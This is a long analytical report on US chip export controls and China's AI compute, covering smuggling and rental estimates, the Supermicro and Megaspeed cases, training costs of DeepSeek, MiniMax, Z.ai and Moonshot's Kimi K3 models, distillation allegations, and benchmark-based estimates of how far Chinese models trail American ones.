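Epoch AI assumes more chips in both years, and better ones. It takes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 to be from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the Financial Times described that year as the most sought-after on the Chinese market. One B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the mix matters nearly as much as the number. (Zakaria's total of 452,000 H100e is higher than the sum of the earlier estimates in the table because he counted each chip smuggled in 2024 as a full H100.)

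The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS ranges for dealers, and both Grunewald and Zakaria commented on Epoch AI's work. All three estimates also depend on what happens to become public. The Supermicro charges alone raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Customs records are a more independent source, though harder to interpret. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping there. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers,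 which anyone can sell to China.

Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade was worth at least $11 billion that year. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100e if all were B200s. One year's trade through these two countries could therefore approach Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through the end of 2025. The calculation is rough because the customs data don't identify the chips.

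SemiAnalysis also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be around 1.1 million H100s, or more H100e if many of the chips are newer. The figure is well above Epoch AI's median, but it covers most of an additional year. It is also hard to check because SemiAnalysis relies partly on private sources and sells the detailed data to subscribers.

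### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the American server maker Supermicro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that the alleged scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS tightened its limits. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls. The founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026) and is due to stand trial in March 2027 (Ron Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

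Sun's plea makes large-scale smuggling very hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how many chips reached China. The $2.5 billion is the value of an intermediary company's purchases. Prosecutors allege that most of these went on to China, but the indictment gives a value only for shipments in April and May 2025, which were worth $510 million. At Epoch AI's conversion, that is about 29,000 H100e, compared with 141,000 for the full $2.5 billion.

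### Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive

The Megaspeed case is at a much earlier stage, and no court has found that the company did anything wrong. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that serves Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is the 50,000 chips in Epoch AI's table. They may be in China, in storage, or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit.

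The US Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation of possible export violations. Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia is looking into whether the chips later left the country, according to AP's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reports that Megaspeed said it takes its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously".

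Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, after President Trump called for his return. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the Justice Department had not concluded whether the woman was a spy, and that Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

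On December 3 Huang told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The scandal drew a lot of attention but added almost nothing to the count. Huang's statement matters mainly because the company with the most to lose from tighter controls no longer disputes that smuggling happens.

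### Why renting was lawful

The export rules govern the movement of chips, and customers can rent chips without moving them. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that Chinese customers could legally rent chips even in data centers in the United States. BIS could have required foreign data centers to refuse Chinese customers as a condition of receiving exported chips, but it had little power over sales within the United States.

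Two administrations left the rental loophole open, and Tan suggests possible reasons. American companies earned money from the rentals, US intelligence agencies could perhaps learn what Chinese developers were doing, and Washington kept in reserve a threat it could use only once. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably preferred data centers in third countries because they feared American surveillance.

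The US government also knew little about the scale of the rental business. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad.

### How much China rents

Only a few deals have public chip counts.

| Customer | Supplier or place | Chips | H100e |
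|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai startup | Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | About 5,800 |
| ByteDance | Oracle in Johor, Malaysia; Aolani Cloud | No confirmed count | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Southeast Asia | No confirmed count | Unknown |

ChinaTalk's median estimate for all rented chips is about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The two deals with known chip counts make up about 4 percent of the median. Zakaria used news reports and tender documents to assign ranges to the other known projects, then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. The ByteDance cluster in Johor is the largest single uncertainty. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and none would tell him.

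*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates upper and lower bounds. Of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, about 16 million remain after subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds. Subtracting what the leading American labs use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers lowers the upper bound to 9 million that anyone could rent. The lower bound is the roughly 670,000 H100e that press reports and company statements describe as rented to Chinese companies.

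King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000. The upper limit is hardly an estimate, because China would have to be renting every available chip in the world. China would need to rent about one in nine of them to reach ChinaTalk's median, which is believable. But ChinaTalk and King draw on much the same reporting, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation.

SemiAnalysis has since tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the November rule on remote access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's work. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for its 15,000 chips, or $80,000 each. At that price, $12.58 billion would rent about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100e. Some of this capacity presumably didn't exist yet, so the total isn't directly comparable with the estimates for 2025.

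Counts of smuggled and rented chips can also overlap. If Megaspeed's missing chips are running in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers, they should be counted as rented. China would have the same computing power either way, but smuggling the chips would have broken the law.

### Can rented chips train a large model?

Zakaria qualified his own figure because he thought latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, would probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training. If he is right, about a third of ChinaTalk's total is of little use for building frontier models.

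A reader objected below the article that the distance between China and a foreign data center shouldn't prevent training, which appears to be right, at least for a run that fits in one data center. The heavy traffic between chips stays inside the building, and the engineers in Beijing only start the job, watch it and collect the result. Light in a fiber takes about 45 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Johor and back, which makes no difference to a run that lasts weeks.

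The amount of data isn't a serious obstacle either. Training text of 33 trillion tokens takes up roughly 130 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit line can carry in a little over a day. A finished trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which the same line can carry in about half an hour.

Latency and bandwidth become a problem when a developer spreads one training run over several distant sites. For a model with a trillion parameters, combining the sites' results after each training step could mean sending 2 terabytes every few seconds instead of once at the end. Faster lines and less frequent exchanges would help, but a million H100e scattered across Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and Europe can't easily work as a single cluster. Perhaps this is what Zakaria meant by the "compute pool".

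The size of each site is therefore a better guide than the national total. At a third of peak speed, Tencent's 15,000 B200s could perform about 10^26 operations in 90 days, enough for a serious pretraining run. INF Tech's 2,300 chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 in the same time. Tan thinks INF Tech has enough chips to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. He also writes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips rented in Southeast Asia. If correct, this would settle the dispute.

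The reader who raised the objection suspected that Chinese law was the larger barrier, because it restricts sending users' data abroad. That restriction would affect a company that wanted to train on its customers' conversations or serve Chinese users from Johor, but it matters less for pretraining on public text or for reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

### Porous controls and unmet demand

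Critics are right that the controls were porous. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's for chips rented abroad add up to about 1.7 million H100e, compared with about 1.4 million from legal imports and Chinese factories. Even if both medians are double the true figures, smuggling and renting supplied more than a third of China's compute.

Smuggled chips also sell at a large markup, which shows that the controls have an effect. Epoch AI notes that they can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One broker's chips sold for $103 million, when the manufacturer's price would have been about $50 million. A lab paying a markup in that range gets half to two thirds as many chips for its money.

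The interruption of H20 sales in 2025 shows how far smuggling can replace legal supply. China had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s over roughly five quarters. Each quarter's purchases came to about 300,000 chips, or 44,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power. In the three months after sales stopped, smugglers brought in at least $1 billion worth of other chips, according to the Financial Times. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, also equal to 44,000 H100e, so smuggling replaced all of the lost computing power. But serving users depends heavily on memory speed, and even a B200 reads its memory only about twice as fast as an H20. For that use, the 24,000 smuggled chips could replace at most 48,000 of the 300,000 H20s.

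Renting had no comparable penalty. A company with money could legally rent newer chips abroad than it could buy at home, and the supplier was responsible for repairs. Before November 2026, the controls seem to have changed where large firms such as ByteDance and Tencent used chips more than how many they could use. Chinese companies still wanted more. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarizes a report, based on three unnamed sources, that they were trying to reserve more foreign capacity just before the new rule. Fear of the rule explains why they hurried, but companies with plenty of chips at home would have had less reason to worry.

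Smuggled and rented chips also suit different uses. Smuggled chips are better for secret military work, which a Chinese laboratory would be unwise to run on rented machines that American intelligence might be watching, and for uses such as autonomous weapons, which Tan notes need chips on site. Washington also can't recover smuggled chips once they are in China. Rented chips, probably the larger source, are more useful for training commercial models, but their supply can end when a contract expires or a data center needs a license it doesn't have.

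## What is known about how particular Chinese models were trained

National totals don't show how many chips a particular lab needs to train a competitive model. Technical reports and stock exchange filings give a better idea. Developers publish technical reports voluntarily, and these usually describe a model's design in detail but its hardware only briefly. Listed companies have to disclose what they spend on compute, but not what each model cost.

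### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. A month later it released R1, which it made by training V3 to reason. According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $5.576 million.

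These numbers are consistent with each other. Multiplying 6 by the active parameters and the training tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each H800 would have had to perform about 330 trillion operations per second, a third of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high, and the required rate is only a sixth of that higher peak. About 1,900 chips could have finished the training in two months.

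The $5.576 million covers only V3's official training. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that this excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove part of a design to see how much it contributes. The figure also excludes salaries, the additional training that produced R1, and the cost of buying the chips. At launch price, 1,900 H100s would cost about $65 million.

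Many investors nonetheless compared the figure with the whole budgets of American labs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, nearly 900 times as much. If a Chinese company could match OpenAI for less than $6 million, advanced chips seemed to matter much less than people had thought, and restricting them seemed pointless. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on January 27, 2025.

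Comparing one model with another gives a much smaller gap. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total and that OpenAI's o1 took about 4 × 10^25. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with little additional compute. A tenfold saving would be impressive, but V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, and if algorithms improve threefold a year, that delay accounts for nearly a factor of two.

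The H800s had also been legal to buy, because Nvidia designed them to comply with the October 2022 rule. V3 is therefore good evidence that that rule allowed sales of chips capable of training a strong model. BIS had closed that gap 14 months before V3 came out. V3 provides little evidence about the later rules, because they didn't take away chips that Chinese companies already owned.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls the $5.6 million figure misleading for another reason. It alleges that DeepSeek extracted training data from American models and that the figure omits the true value of that data. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, but most of them, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1. The agencies may mean later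 updates of V3 and R1, but data for those updates can't have made the original run cheaper.

DeepSeek could still have used older models, such as GPT-4o. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) accepts that distillation helps Chinese labs give their models an initial ability to reason, but attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

### What the MiniMax and Z.ai filings show

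Denain and Wu compared the research compute spending in MiniMax's and Z.ai's listing documents with the estimated cost of training the models each company released. To convert a model's FLOP into dollars, they divided by the useful speed of an H800 and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25 percent utilization and $2 an hour, for example, 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. They allowed a one-quarter delay between the spending and a model's release.

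| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |

If DeepSeek divided its spending in a similar way, a final run of $5.6 million would imply $25 million to $58 million of research compute. This estimate is rough, but it is probably closer to the cost of developing V3 than $5.6 million is.

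Denain and Wu used the shares to test the prediction that a company catching up with the leaders can copy them, and so needs fewer experiments and spends a larger share of its compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, close to Z.ai's.

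The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. Z.ai's filing covers only compute bought from outside suppliers and leaves out research on the company's own machines, so the true share for final runs is probably below 12.3 percent.

Together the two companies spent $357 million on research compute. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025, more than eleven times as much, although the periods don't match exactly. The filings can't show how much of this gap the export controls caused, because both companies are far smaller than Anthropic and would have bought less compute even without the controls. MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud companies, so the compute it can use depends more on its budget and its suppliers' chips than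 on what it could import itself.

### DeepSeek V4 and training on Huawei chips

DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Each training token therefore takes about a third more arithmetic than for V3. Pretraining V4 Pro on as much text as V3 was trained on would take 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and twice as much text would take 8.7 × 10^24. At a third of peak speed, about 3,400 H100s could complete the larger training run in three months.

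Neither a model's design nor the hardware that later runs it shows which chips its developer trained it on. Running a finished model on Huawei's Ascend chips is much easier than training one on them. Answering users requires only the forward pass, and a fault interrupts a few conversations. In training, thousands of chips have to stay in step for weeks, and one failed chip can stop the whole run. The software also has to handle the backward pass and the constant exchange of results between chips.

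The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, with encouragement from Chinese officials, had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. It ran into repeated technical problems, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for running the model.

Large models can be trained on Ascend chips, however. In 2025, Huawei's researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on about 6,000 of them at 30 percent utilization. That is a respectable rate, but Huawei designs the chips, writes their software and has an interest in showing that they work, so its success is weak evidence of how soon a startup could do the same.

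### What Moonshot disclosed about Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights and a technical report by the end of the month. The launch post, Kimi (2026), gives the total parameter count as 2.8 trillion, but not the number of tokens, chips or operations used in training. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a detailed reading of the technical report, puts the active parameters at 104 billion. Moonshot's previous major model, K2, had 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Each training token therefore takes a little over three times as much computation for K3 as it did for K2.

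Much of K3's design reduces the load on memory and on the links between chips. Most of its layers contain 896 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to 16 of them. Passing tokens to experts moves a lot of data between chips, so Moonshot first compresses each token to half its usual width. In a standard model, every layer uses more memory as the text gets longer. In K3, only 24 of the 93 layers do this, and the rest use a fixed amount. This cuts memory use on long texts by up to about three quarters.

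For reinforcement learning, Moonshot built 51 million sandboxes, small virtual computers where the model can run programs and edit files. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) says that Moonshot first trained nine specialist models this way and then distilled them into one. The student model attempts tasks itself, and the specialists give it detailed feedback on each attempt. DeepSeek used the same method for V4, with more than ten specialists. K3 is a distilled model by Moonshot's own account, but the models it learned from directly were Moonshot's own.

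Moonshot says that K3's design and training methods are together about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, so they get the same improvement from 40 percent of the compute. Moonshot made that measurement itself, but the claim is plausible because K2 came out a year earlier and typical estimates of algorithmic progress are about threefold a year.

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, gave a less convincing explanation. According to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), he credited an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) with making 20 trillion tokens as effective as 40 trillion. This appears to be MuonClip, which Moonshot had already used for K2. K3 uses a refined version, but the original can't explain K3's improvement over K2.

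Huang's figure of 20 trillion tokens may have been only an example, but it is a reasonable middle case for estimating K3's pretraining. The table also shows estimates for K2's token count and for 40 trillion tokens. The estimates assume a 90-day run at a third of peak 16-bit speed.

| Tokens | Pretraining FLOP | H100s needed | B200s needed | H20s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3,800 | 1,700 | 25,000 |
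| 20 trillion | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4,900 | 2,100 | 33,000 |
| 40 trillion | 2.5 × 10^25 | 9,800 | 4,300 | 65,000 |

In the middle case, pretraining would cost about $21 million at $2 per H100-hour and occupy less than 0.2 percent of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk found China could use. A national chip shortage doesn't prevent a run of this size. It is more likely to limit the work the table leaves out, such as failed experiments, the specialist models, the millions of sandbox attempts and serving users. If Moonshot used a tenth to a quarter of its research compute for final runs, as the other companies did, it would have needed several times as many chip-hours as the table suggests.

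In the last stages of K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the Moonshot team's kernel optimization, which means rewriting the small programs that run on the chips to make them faster.

### The Nvidia servers in Thailand

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using restricted chips. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he wrote that the company had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell generation. A standard rack holds 72 of its GPUs, so about thirty racks would be enough for the middle case in the table.

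Kratsios's two allegations differ legally. Moonshot is a Beijing company, so selling it these servers anywhere outside the United States would have required a license. Renting time on someone else's servers in Thailand was generally lawful until November, so if Moonshot only rented, it may not have broken any export rules.

The rental claim is believable because other Chinese companies were also renting chips. Moonshot later tried to rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia but dropped the $150 million deal after the November rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the price Tencent paid in Japan, that sum would have covered about 1,900 B200s, nearly enough to complete another K3-sized pretraining run every three months. Moonshot also recommends running K3 on systems that link 64 or more chips. A GB300 rack fits that description,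 but Huawei also sells systems of that size.

It is much less certain that Moonshot trained K3 on the servers. Kratsios said only that training was the "likely" purpose and gave no number of chips. The launch post mentions Nvidia's H20, but only for testing. By the table's arithmetic, 33,000 H20s, about 2 percent of the number China bought legally, could have pretrained K3. It is unclear whether Moonshot, a startup of 300 people, had access to that many. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment on the accusation.

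What K3 implies about the controls depends on which chips Moonshot used to train it. If Moonshot used GB300s abroad, K3 shows what a talented team can do with some of the world's best chips, which supports restricting rentals. If it used H20s, then chips the US government allowed were enough to train a model like K3.

### Did K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, and had built an internal platform for extracting outputs from American models while avoiding detection. He presented no evidence that K3 incorporated Fable 5's outputs, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers quickly objected to this lack of evidence.

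In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated the charge more formally, stating that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3 and had used American models to improve fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software engineering and mathematics. The claim deserves to be taken seriously because the three agencies have access to intelligence and company records. But they didn't say how much data was "significant" or how they knew that it went into K3. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone use. Along with the confused dates in the DeepSeek section, this suggests careless editing at the very least.

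In Moonshot's best-known reply, its employee Randy Xia said that Fable 5 came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. But July 1 was probably the date Fable 5 returned, not the date it was first released. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12 and that they were back on July 1. Moonshot may therefore have been able to collect outputs before June 12 as well.

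Even with a few additional weeks, Moonshot couldn't have based K3's pretraining on Fable 5. But a developer can add a batch of new examples during post-training in days, and the uses that the agencies describe are all part of post-training, so the timing doesn't rule out their claim. The timing does make it unlikely that Fable 5 was the main source of K3's abilities. Older Claude models, several of which are on the agencies' list, had been available for much longer.

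Moonshot's launch post reports results for Fable 5 on several benchmarks and notes that the model hit "fallbacks" on 35 percent of the tasks in one of them. Someone working on Moonshot's tests could therefore use Fable 5, though an outside party ran at least some of them. Moonshot can't argue that the model was unavailable, but access doesn't prove distillation, since every lab tests its competitors' models.

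Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, as Fedasiuk recounts. These could be strong evidence of distillation if he meant hidden patterns that American companies planted in their outputs, but they are weak evidence if he meant that Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude. Z.ai's GLM-5 often does this, but Denain and Wu give it little weight because a model can pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web. K3 has another innocent source of such traces, because Moonshot trained it to work inside several coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code.

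Several outside researchers think K3 is too good for distillation to be the main explanation. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that any such distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He credits Moonshot with doing the known things well, including data, algorithms, architecture and training environments. According to 李's article, Dean Ball of OpenAI also conceded that distillation couldn't account for K3's performance. His concession is stronger evidence than praise from a neutral observer would be, because he works for a competitor and is hostile to open-weight models.

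The technical record supports them. A developer can't copy an AI system's design from its answers, and Moonshot has published the code for much of K3's design. The sandboxes let K3 learn from its own successes and failures, so its abilities didn't have to come from a teacher model. But Moonshot could have combined a better design with borrowed data. For example, it could have used Claude's outputs to train its nine specialists, then distilled them into K3 exactly as it described.

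The day before Kratsios's post, Huang Zhenxin denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model. His denial does not rule out that Moonshot trained on some outputs from American models, and it probably did, given how specific the agencies' allegation is. But the agencies go too far, at least in K3's case, when they call distillation the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. Measuring how much it helped would require training K3 again without the American data, and only Moonshot knows which data that is.

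## How far Chinese models trail, and what benchmark gaps can show

Both sides of the dispute base arguments on how close Kimi K3 came to the best American models. Estimates of its capability lag, the time since a US model first reached the same level, range from a couple of weeks to about five months. They differ mainly because analysts used different tests.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

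A single benchmark is a poor guide to progress over several years, because the best models end up scoring close to 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks instead. Epoch AI assumes that one number describes a model's general capability and that two numbers describe a benchmark. Its difficulty is the capability needed to score 50 percent, and its slope is how quickly scores rise around that point:

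expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Models don't all need scores on the same tests, but each needs scores on at least four.

The same gap in capability can produce very different score gaps, depending on how hard the benchmark is. In Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026, K3 has a capability of 157.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a capability of 162.5. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, K3 should score 37 percent and Fable 5 should score 62 percent. On an easier benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 140, they should score 97 and 99 percent.

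The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and other scores shift slightly as new results come in. The scores are also uncertain. K3's 90 percent interval (154.7 to 159.7) just overlaps with Fable 5's (159.3 to 165.8).

### Turning points into months

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. At the current rate, five points is a little over four months of progress. But Fable 5 was five weeks old when K3 came out on July 16, so the lag has to be measured from the date when US models reached K3's score.

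OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 156.2, on February 5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which scores 158.6, on March 5. K3's score falls between them, so its lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The trend line reaches K3's score around February 10, which gives a lag of 5.1 months. Across the 90 percent interval for K3's score, the trend line gives a lag of 3 to 7 months.

The table applies the first method to earlier Chinese models, each of which had the highest Chinese score when it came out.

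| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3–3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0–6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 |

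Epoch AI has made a similar comparison for every day from 2023 to the end of 2025, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old. R1 shortened the lag because DeepSeek built a reasoning model within months of OpenAI's first one. The lag grew again in late 2025. By the end of the year, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag was more than 8 months.

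The lag grows by a month every month until the next strong Chinese release, then drops, so measuring it on release day makes Chinese labs look closer than they usually are. By September 1, no Chinese model had beaten K3, and the lag was back to about six months.

Averages can also mislead. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. It compares those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so the gap in points suggests a considerably longer lag than four months.

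### Weeks or months?

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had caught up with models that defined the US frontier "just weeks ago". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also put the gap at a couple of weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) measured a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. Artificial Analysis sets its benchmark weights by hand and gives 58 percent to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths. The ECI gives more weight to tests that separate strong models from weaker ones.

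K3's abilities are uneven, so how it compares with other models depends heavily on the test. In a ranking of web page code based on human votes, K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer K3's page about 57 percent of the time. But K3 solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions. As scaling01 points out, K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on that benchmark.

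Although the Artificial Analysis index is probably the better guide for programmers choosing which model to buy, the ECI is better for judging export controls, because US officials worry most about the hardest things a model can do. Five months is therefore a more useful estimate of K3's overall lag than a few weeks.

All these figures measure how long ago US models passed K3's level. China may take longer than that to reach the current American level. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, about 11 months after its launch. The estimate fell to about 9 months when based only on the faster progress of Moonshot or Z.ai. These forecasts extend short trends, and one good release could prove them wrong.

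### Autumn 2026

American companies soon moved ahead again. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of Artificial Analysis' index, with a score of 53. Six weeks later, on October 23, China's Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55, as Willison (2026) reports. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher.

Results are very different on a second test, Sudo L7. Its 60 tasks require the judgment of a senior software engineer, such as choosing a design or recognizing that correct code shouldn't be released. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports the scores.

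| Model | Artificial Analysis index | Sudo L7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 45.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 16.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | 32.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 31.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 16.1% |

K3.1 Pro scored about half as high as GPT-6 Astra on sudo L7, despite beating it on the index. Chip shortages don't obviously explain the difference, because Google's Gemini 4 Argon did no better than K3.1 Pro, and Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

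OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, the latest major Chinese model, on November 23. It runs some of its layers several times for each token, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. This takes less memory than adding new layers would, but just as much computation.

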